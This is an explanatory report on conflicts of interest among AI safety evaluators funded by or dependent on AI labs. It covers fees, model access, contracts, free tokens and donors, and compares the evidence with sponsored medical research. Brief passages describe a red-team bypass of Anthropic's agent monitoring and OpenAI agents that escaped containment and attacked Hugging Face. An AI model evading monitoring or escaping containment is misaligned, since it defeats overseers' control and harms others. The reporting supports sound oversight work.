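# Conflicts of interest when AI labs fund safety research and control access to audits

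## What is a conflict of interest in AI safety work, and what do labs control?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, pay for part of the outside research on whether those models are safe. They also decide which outsiders may examine an unreleased model or an internal system, and their contracts often specify what those outsiders may publish. This arrangement gives researchers evidence they could not get otherwise, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company they are judging.

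Suppose a nonprofit tests how well a lab monitors its internal AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. The nonprofit finds that the monitoring misses much of what it should catch, although the lab has told the public that it works. Nobody at the lab asks for silence, but the nonprofit's next study needs one of the lab's unreleased models, and the lab can refuse access without giving a reason. The nonprofit's director has to decide whether to publish the finding as it stands, soften the summary, or hold the result back for further work.

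METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It acknowledged in one report that its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of labs' computing power give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with the labs, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Conflict of interest, bias, misconduct and capture

The usual definition comes from medicine. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional owes to others, such as sound research. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues, according to the passage reproduced in Columbia University's *Conflict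 of Interest*. In the nonprofit's case, the primary interest is giving accurate information to the people who will rely on its report, and the secondary interest is getting to do the next study.

A conflict of interest is therefore a fact about someone's position and, as *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* explains, requires no particular behaviour. A brave director and a timid one would have the same conflict, and pointing it out accuses neither of dishonesty. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* sets out the Institute of Medicine's test for how severe a conflict is, which considers how likely the secondary interest is to do damage and how serious the damage would be. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the extent of the relationship and the professional's discretion. By that test, the nonprofit's conflict is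 severe if a single lab supplies most of its material and the finding depends on a judgement call.

Bias is skewed judgement. It can occur without a conflict of interest, and a person with a conflict can still judge fairly. Misconduct is a breach of the rules of research, such as inventing data. Softening a summary rarely amounts to misconduct, which makes it hard to police. Capture occurs when an institution gradually comes to serve those it should be checking. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator's dependence on revenue from AI companies makes it less useful to everyone else who relies on its results. A familiar precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid the firm about $25 million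 for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Because of the consulting, the firm was auditing work it had helped to design.

People disagree about whether strong convictions count as conflicts too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists political and ideological conflicts among those AI evaluators face, and describes them as harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue against this broader usage in biomedicine. In their view, a conflict involves an interest that a person could in principle give up, that pushes judgement in a consistent direction, and whose influence can spread well beyond one individual. Shares meet the first condition because a scientist can sell them, but training in chemistry does not. The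 broader usage can also be used to remove critics. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of experts who stood aside from US drug advisory committees over "intellectual conflicts of interest". In that analysis, each case led to a decision that favoured industry, and no committee had excluded an expert for supporting a product.

Dependence on a lab for access fits their narrower meaning well. Someone else could in principle guarantee the access, the dependence pushes researchers to favor the lab, and one lab can put that pressure on everyone who studies its models. A sincere belief that AI is or isn't dangerous fits poorly, though it comes closer when a career or a donation depends on holding it.

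### Who does the outside work

Academics study AI models mostly through products any customer can use, sometimes with free credits from the labs. Nonprofit evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio mainly tests for biological risks. Commercial evaluators range from small firms that try to break a model's safeguards to the consultancy Accenture, which has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools. Governments run their own institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

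The field is small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff in total, including over 100 technical staff at the UK institute and 15 to 20 people at Apollo Research. Several of these authors work for evaluators that stand to gain from the wider auditing they recommend.

Research, evaluation and audit have different purposes. Researchers might study whether training can teach a model to hide its goals. Evaluators would measure how often one particular model does so in a set of tests. Auditors would check whether the lab ran the tests it committed to in its safety policy and whether the results support its public claims, then report their findings to people who rely on them, such as regulators, insurers or customers. Auditors need a stated standard and enough evidence to judge whether the lab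 meets it.

Much of the work that outsiders loosely call auditing has lacked these conditions. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that labs had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditing in their full sense did not yet exist for the most advanced AI by the end of 2025. They did count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

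### Five things a lab can control

Money is the most visible of the five things labs control. Labs pay fees, make grants and give away computing credits. Their choice of which questions to fund can leave others unstudied, even if nobody suppresses a result. A contract can make an auditor's fee independent of the findings, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report.

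Labs decide how much access evaluators get to models and data. A lab may only let an evaluator send questions to a model and read the answers, or it may also share the model's intermediate reasoning, internal parameters and training records, and let the evaluator speak to the staff who built it. The lab also decides how long the evaluator has. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with one OpenAI model before its release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. An evaluator with little time and limited access will find less to criticise, and one that hopes for more access next time has a reason to soften its criticism.

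Contracts can also give the lab the right to read a draft, remove passages or delay publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluators who work inside labs, mentions exit clauses that would let a lab withdraw before any findings appear. A lab can use such terms to remove a criticism or hold it back until the model is on sale. The terms can also lead an evaluator to write the first draft with the lab's reviewer in mind.

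When a lab launches a model, it can choose whether to name its outside evaluators. Readers use these names to decide whom to trust, and if the lab cites a respected evaluator, they may mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement. Brundage and colleagues report that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without identifying the assessors, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors may discuss the work. When the assessors are unnamed, nobody can ask them whether the lab's summary is fair.

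Individual researchers can have a conflict of interest even if the evaluator they work for takes no money from labs. Labs hire from the small group of people who can test their models, so a researcher who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Many experts also already hold shares in labs, and former employees of privately held companies may be unable to sell theirs at short notice. Bank regulators have long recognised the problem of future employment, and US law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior examiners taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

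A lab can use all five kinds of control without making a threat, and sometimes without meaning to influence anyone. For example, a lab that chooses when to invite reviews may do so when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues warn of this selection effect, a bias caused by the choice of who or what to examine, which can occur even if every examiner is honest.

### Why outsiders depend on the labs

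An evaluator could avoid most of these pressures by using only public products and taking nothing from the labs. Many critics work this way and can learn a lot about how a released model behaves. But they cannot see the models a lab uses only internally, the earlier versions it saved during training, or the logs of what its agents did.

Finding a flaw in a lab's safety systems can depend on inside access. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, which then bypassed the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A lab could build a copy of such a system for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would struggle to confirm that it matched the constantly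 changing original.

Evaluators who design their own tests can still lack independence if others control the resources they need. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and distinguished authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. Evaluators who had authority over the design but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small and rests on published documents. The result also follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which requires evaluators to be able to speak freely, repeat their tests and keep their programme going. That definition still suits the nonprofit's situation, because being free to publish one report is less useful if the lab can prevent the next one.

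Labs have good reasons to keep some of this material private. Details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or of how its safeguards work, could help an attacker. Every outside connection to a model's parameters gives thieves another way to steal them. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain files. Competitors would also benefit from learning a lab's methods. Evaluators keep some test questions private too, because developers can train models on the answers once the questions are published.

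Fear of embarrassment or lawsuits is a weaker reason for labs to withhold information. The fear has some basis. A US court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a lab may expect the same to happen with a frank safety report. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that labs will largely have to accept such risks, because an assessment that could never reveal anything improper would reassure nobody. They would allow redactions to protect sensitive material, but not to hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

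Outside readers cannot easily tell whether a redaction is necessary or merely convenient. Brundage and colleagues judge that labs and evaluators currently disclose far less than legitimate secrecy would allow. One remedy is to let the evaluator read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done for an Anthropic report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

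### Grades of auditor independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for audits of AI agents that grades the auditor's position from 0 to 3 according to who controls the auditor. Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent or its operators review their own work |
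| 1 | A second team does the review, within the same organisation and reporting line |
| 2 | The audited company engages and pays a separate organisation |
| 3 | Another party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |

The two authors place most outside audits of algorithms today at grade 2. They also grade whether the auditor relies on the same AI model and tools as the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit by a regulator's appointee would therefore score 0 overall if the appointee used the audited company's own model to examine records that the company's system had written about itself.

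The scale ranks incentives but does not measure how much they change what auditors report. To calculate how many faults an audit would reveal, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. Their results imply assumed rates of 90% for an auditor that the company pays and 100% for one that another party appoints. Because these rates are assumed, the calculation cannot show that changing who pays makes auditors more candid.

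The nonprofit in the opening example also fits the scale badly. If it is funded by donations, as METR is, it does not match grade 2, because the lab does not pay it. It does not reach grade 3 either, because it still needs the lab's permission to start its next study.

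## Who pays for outside safety research, and which money do evaluators refuse?

AI labs support outside researchers through fees, grants and free use of models. Lab money also reaches them indirectly, when a lab's founders, employees or early investors donate wealth that came from its shares. Evaluators disagree about which of this support they can accept. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research asks the same companies to pay the going rate.

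### Fees, grants and fellowships

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture directly and gave the urgency of the work as its reason. Anthropic also said that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture already had a business promoting Anthropic's tools, so it now has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy.

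Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, takes both fees and donations. Epoch's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and several pieces of work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants do, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients. Before taking a job, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects these to gain most in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives Epoch a financial stake in the industry it measures, though it may be sensible budgeting.

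Epoch gives dates and amounts for almost all donations of $70,000 or more. It gives dates but no amounts for its contracts with labs, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore work out how heavily Epoch depends on its largest donor, but not how heavily it depends on OpenAI.

Labs also give grants, usually to study a topic rather than to evaluate the lab itself. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that year, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. The money came from the four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. That December OpenAI offered its own $10 million in grants, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. A grant creates a milder conflict of interest than a fee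 for an evaluation, at least until the research touches on the funder's products or the researcher needs another grant.

### Two policies on payment

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It kept to this policy in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI asked it to help investigate how the company's agents had escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) took the opposite approach to payment.

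| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | Refuses it | Generally asks for a fair market rate; refuses any fee that depends on the outcome |
| Other money from labs | Refuses it | Refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Donations from lab employees | Refuses them, including gifts made at an employee's direction | Published norms don't cover them |
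| Free use of models | Accepts it | Published norms don't cover it |
| Conflicts among staff or in the organisation | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments | Removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from work on that organisation |

METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep its work accurate. The freedom to choose questions matters because a paying client usually decides which model to test, for which risks, and for how long. METR has been able to test models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either developer's involvement.

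The drawback is that donors pay to test the products of very rich companies, and the amount of testing depends on what donors are willing to give. A lab also gets a respected outside opinion in exchange for some access and computing power, which is less than a consultancy would charge for the same work.

Apollo's policy is generally to charge labs the market rate until the field matures enough for other mechanisms. Apollo argues that evaluators should get fair pay for skilled work, and wants evaluation to develop like larger, well-established industries. A market rate guards against inflated fees, which could work as disguised gifts, and very low fees, which would leave someone else covering the lab's costs. Apollo also refuses separate grants and investments, which closes off an easy way for a lab to reward a friendly report after the contract has ended.

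But even with a fixed fee, an auditor may go easy on a lab to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues made this point about auditors in general, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government-licensed evaluators, warned that evaluators who rely on the big labs for revenue could start approving whatever they are shown.

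Recusal doesn't solve this either, because Apollo can take an employee who owns shares in a lab off an evaluation, but it can't remove its own interest in the lab's fees. That interest is more serious the larger the share of Apollo's income that comes from the lab, and Apollo's published norms give no figures. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one client can afford to lose that client, but it might have to lay people off if the share were half.

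METR's policy is the stricter of the two on money. It leaves the evaluator dependent on labs in another way, through the models themselves.

### Free tokens

Labs charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. An agent that works for hours can use millions of tokens. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have provided them. The free tokens therefore support METR's general work as well as its tests of a particular lab's models.

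In *FYI*, an undated appeal for donations, METR listed free model access among its own "conflicting incentives". At the time, several labs were giving it free access for research even when it had no evaluation under way.

Free tokens make METR dependent on labs in two ways. For models already on sale, the tokens save METR money, and it could replace them by paying the normal price. METR describes the amount only as significant. If it published what the tokens would cost at the normal price, readers could compare that sum with its donations. For unreleased models, METR couldn't use donations to replace access that a lab withdrew, because the lab doesn't sell it.

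METR's list of model evaluation reports suggests how much it relies on developers' cooperation. Of the 15 reports listed from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose parameters anyone can download. METR can test American models after release as an ordinary customer, but every listed report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model involved the developer.

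METR took no money from the companies under its earlier agreements or those for its 2026 report, but refusing fees did not give it full control over what it published. Some of the earlier agreements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The agreements for that report gave the participating companies no right to approve it, which METR called a meaningful improvement.

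### METR's growth and its donors

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing that CNBC cited. METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to mid-August 2026.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, whereas the 2024 figure covers only that year's contributions. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. That commitment exceeded all the contributions METR recorded in 2024, so at least part of it must belong to other years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts the $71 million into an annual rate of $142 million, which would be right only if METR raised $71 million every six months.

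The growth is still large. METR's donors are more varied than those of many groups in the field, and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that other donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger.

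A wide donor base means METR could publish something that one foundation disliked, lose its grant and carry on. But the list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether the $71 million came in many moderate gifts or mostly in one or two large ones. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR's confidentiality levels, which range from public to tightly restricted, apply to information about funding and relationships with labs. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but METR could publish its largest donor's share of the total without naming anyone.

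The new money might also slightly reduce METR's dependence on labs, since some of it could pay for tokens. Hiring seems to be the harder problem. METR wrote in its earlier appeal that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree, because it had to compete with fast-rising salaries at AI companies. By September 2026, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that METR struggled to find enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

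Many people with the skills to evaluate AI models have worked at a lab. Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have worked at Anthropic. Their experience helps them judge a lab's claims, but they may still have friends at a former employer or own shares in it. Refusing a lab's money doesn't remove these personal ties.

### Wealth from lab shares

Donations from people who own shares in a lab could soon far exceed all of these sums. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also matches gifts of shares from its 5,300 employees with shares of its own. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027, so most of this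 money hasn't yet reached any charity.

Some of the money that Anthropic employees say they'll give away may go to the people who check the company's work. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage severe risks. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the new version recommends that major AI companies commission reviews from independent bodies with no financial interest in them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out a complication, writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might act as reviewers.

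When METR wrote its earlier appeal, it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by anyone employed by a frontier AI company. The stricter rule makes sense because a single early lab employee could now give as much as a large foundation.

The rule as METR summarises it mentions current employees, but not former employees who have kept their shares, or early investors. Lab employees' money could also reach METR through pooled funds. METR already receives money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and from the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both organisations to benefit from donations by Anthropic staff. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund without mentioning METR, and the fund's managers then choose to support METR.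 The employee hasn't donated to METR or directed the gift, but Anthropic shares have still helped to pay for the evaluation of Anthropic. METR could address this by asking funds to keep lab employees' money out of any grant it receives.

The labs' own charitable bodies pose a similar problem. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth about $75 billion at the offering valuation, or roughly a thousand times what METR raised in six months. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, such a company doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns under US law, though Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities. An evaluator that refuses company money should easily decide to refuse a grant from this fund.

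The OpenAI Foundation is a less obvious case because it is a nonprofit, but it controls OpenAI, and its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in late 2025. Among its main areas of interest is AI resilience, which means preparing society for harm from AI. A grant from the foundation wouldn't formally come from an AI company, but it would come from an owner whose wealth depends largely on OpenAI's success.

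This money can shape the field without donors pressuring anyone. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that charities tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is". If Anthropic's employees mostly support groups that test models, and rarely support groups that want to halt AI development, the first kind will grow faster. Even if each employee gives sincerely, this selection effect would mean that anyone surveying outside opinion finds more of the views that lab employees like to fund. This is still a prediction, because employees have mostly not made these donations yet.

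### Coefficient Giving and its ties to Anthropic

These indirect ties are hard to assess for the largest existing funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends and makes grants in fields from global health to AI safety. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

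Some safety organisations depend heavily on Coefficient's money. Coefficient gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Its grants to Epoch since 2022 total about $47.8 million, or around 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. This share excludes small gifts and paid work.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Redwood had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack and later test OpenAI's monitoring. Its earlier accounts suggest that such a group's income can be unstable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, says that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million, though the article acknowledges that a grant may simply have ended. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind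 of safety organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

Coefficient has several publicly known connections to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass made a much stronger allegation in a post that drew nearly five million views. According to Protos, Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which in turn support METR, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos said it had not checked these claims.

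Part of the claim has support. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025, and estimated its value at $500 million that November. Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, or as much as $12 billion at the offering valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in "our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, although it groups private investments under general headings. The public record therefore doesn't establish which nonprofit owns the shares.

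The link to METR is weaker. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. The list isn't complete, and money could have passed through a pooled fund, but nothing in it supports the claim that METR relies on Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is otherwise critical of the field's funding, says that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR then deliberately diversified its funding. METR's reviews haven't all been favourable. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems.

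Moskovitz's reply deals with personal profit, but an institution can also have a conflict of interest. A charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic prospers, even if nobody connected with it profits personally. The people who run it might sincerely believe that a higher share price would save lives, and this could make an unwelcome finding about Anthropic harder for them to accept. They might also be pleased when their grantees found faults at a competitor such as OpenAI.

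Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relationships that might matter, including relatives, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Coefficient also forbids staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. These rules contradict the newsletter's claim that no mechanism exists to keep Karnofsky's position from influencing grants, since a grant investigator close to him would have to declare the relationship. But the public summary covers only Coefficient's team and doesn't address shares that the main donors, or nonprofits they control, may hold in a company that grantees evaluate.

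Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal could also reflect a disagreement about whether a pause is wise or whether campaigning works, so it doesn't prove a motive by itself. Berger has said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer, which reported the accusation, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants. Transformer gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, which it disclosed in the article.

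The newsletter says that Coefficient and its predecessor have directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all the funding it could trace. Later it gives the same figure for Coefficient's grants to all causes since 2011. The later description can't be right, because WFTV puts total giving at more than $8 billion since 2014.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, combines the roles of investor and donor more directly. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to organisations working on risks to humanity's future. Epoch lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and another $646,000 from the fund in 2026. METR thanks donors who acted on the fund's recommendations. METR's ban on donations from lab employees doesn't cover this money, because Tallinn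 is an investor.

Tallinn's donations don't necessarily favour Anthropic. He has spent years paying for research on the dangers of AI, and may have invested in the company for the same reason. An evaluator still can't easily separate his donations from his investment, and a reader who knows only the fund's name might not realise that the money comes from an Anthropic investor.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, is the most pointed example. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the rating method, and Anthropic consistently ranks first. The newsletter also says that SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts, but it prints no reply from SaferAI. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7,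 which simple favouritism would not easily explain. Anthropic may rank first because its safety practices are better than its competitors', or because the scoring rewards the practices it has chosen. Readers could investigate the second possibility more easily if SaferAI listed its funders and advisers beside the scores.

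## Does a sponsor's money change what research finds?

Nobody can tell from a single case, such as SaferAI's rating of Anthropic, whether a funder's money made a difference. Medicine has thousands of cases, and reports of clinical trials usually name the funder, so researchers can compare how often trials with different funders favour the product. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer favour it more often, though the reasons are harder to establish.

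### The evidence from medicine

The main summary of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. It included 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

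For each outcome, the team calculated a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with that outcome divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common in both groups.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
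| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 70 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 89 of every 100 sponsored studies did. A 2003 review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, reported an odds ratio of 4.05, which sounds much larger. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for common events an odds ratio is much higher than a risk ratio. With the same 70% baseline, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 90 of every 100 sponsored studies were favourable. The two reviews may therefore agree more closely than their ratios suggest.

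Lisa Bero, the 2017 review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that drug company funding biases results and conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the review rates the evidence as only moderate on effectiveness, low on conclusions and very low on harms. The team also couldn't combine the 19 papers on the size of drugs' effects, partly because they reported their data differently. The review therefore shows that sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often, but not how far they overstate its benefits.

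Research on drinks has a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the 35 intervention studies, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

A drug company may drop weak candidates early and pay for large trials only of those it expects to succeed, while a public funder may pay to test a drug with a small chance of success. Company-funded trials would then have better results even if every researcher did the same honest work.

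Trials that compare two drugs directly partly test this explanation. If quality alone decided the outcome, the better drug would win regardless of who paid. Lundh said in UCSF's *Industry Funding Changes Study Results, Research Shows* (2012) that the sponsor's own drug won most often in sponsored comparisons. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) examined 319 such trials published in 2011, each with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of them, and industry funding was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a favourable finding. These results don't show that anyone distorted a trial, because a company might fund only the comparisons it expects to win.

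Reviews of published research offer another check, because reviewers can all read the same studies. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero investigated why review articles on passive smoking had reached different conclusions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find links between passive smoking and lung cancer. Differences between products can't explain that gap. But tobacco companies may have hired people who already doubted the link, in which case the money didn't cause their doubts.

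To isolate the effect of payment, a study would have to vary only the payment. Even an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed other rules along with how the auditors were paid. The medical comparisons are observational, and they make it very likely that sponsored research as a whole favours sponsors, but they don't show how much of this comes from changes in researchers' judgement.

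Poor workmanship doesn't seem to explain why sponsored studies are more favourable. None of the 13 studies of research methods in the 2003 review found that industry-funded work was of lower quality. In the Cochrane review, sponsored trials did better than others at keeping patients or researchers unaware of who received which treatment (blinding). Lundh and his colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for bias miss whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable. An AI evaluation could likewise follow good practice and still favour the lab that funded it.

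### Where a sponsor can influence research

A sponsor can first influence findings when it chooses the research question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, and how tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, but readers may still misjudge how much sugar contributes to obesity, or smoking to lung cancer, because so much of the research is about other causes.

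A study's design can determine its result before anyone collects data. Some trials aim to show only that a drug isn't worse than its rival by more than a set margin, which is easier than showing that it's better. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials with this or a similar design in its sample of direct comparisons had favourable results.

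Researchers also choose what to measure. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Calculating whether a drug is worth its price requires even more judgement, because the analyst must make assumptions about costs and benefits years ahead. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the statin it assessed was good value.

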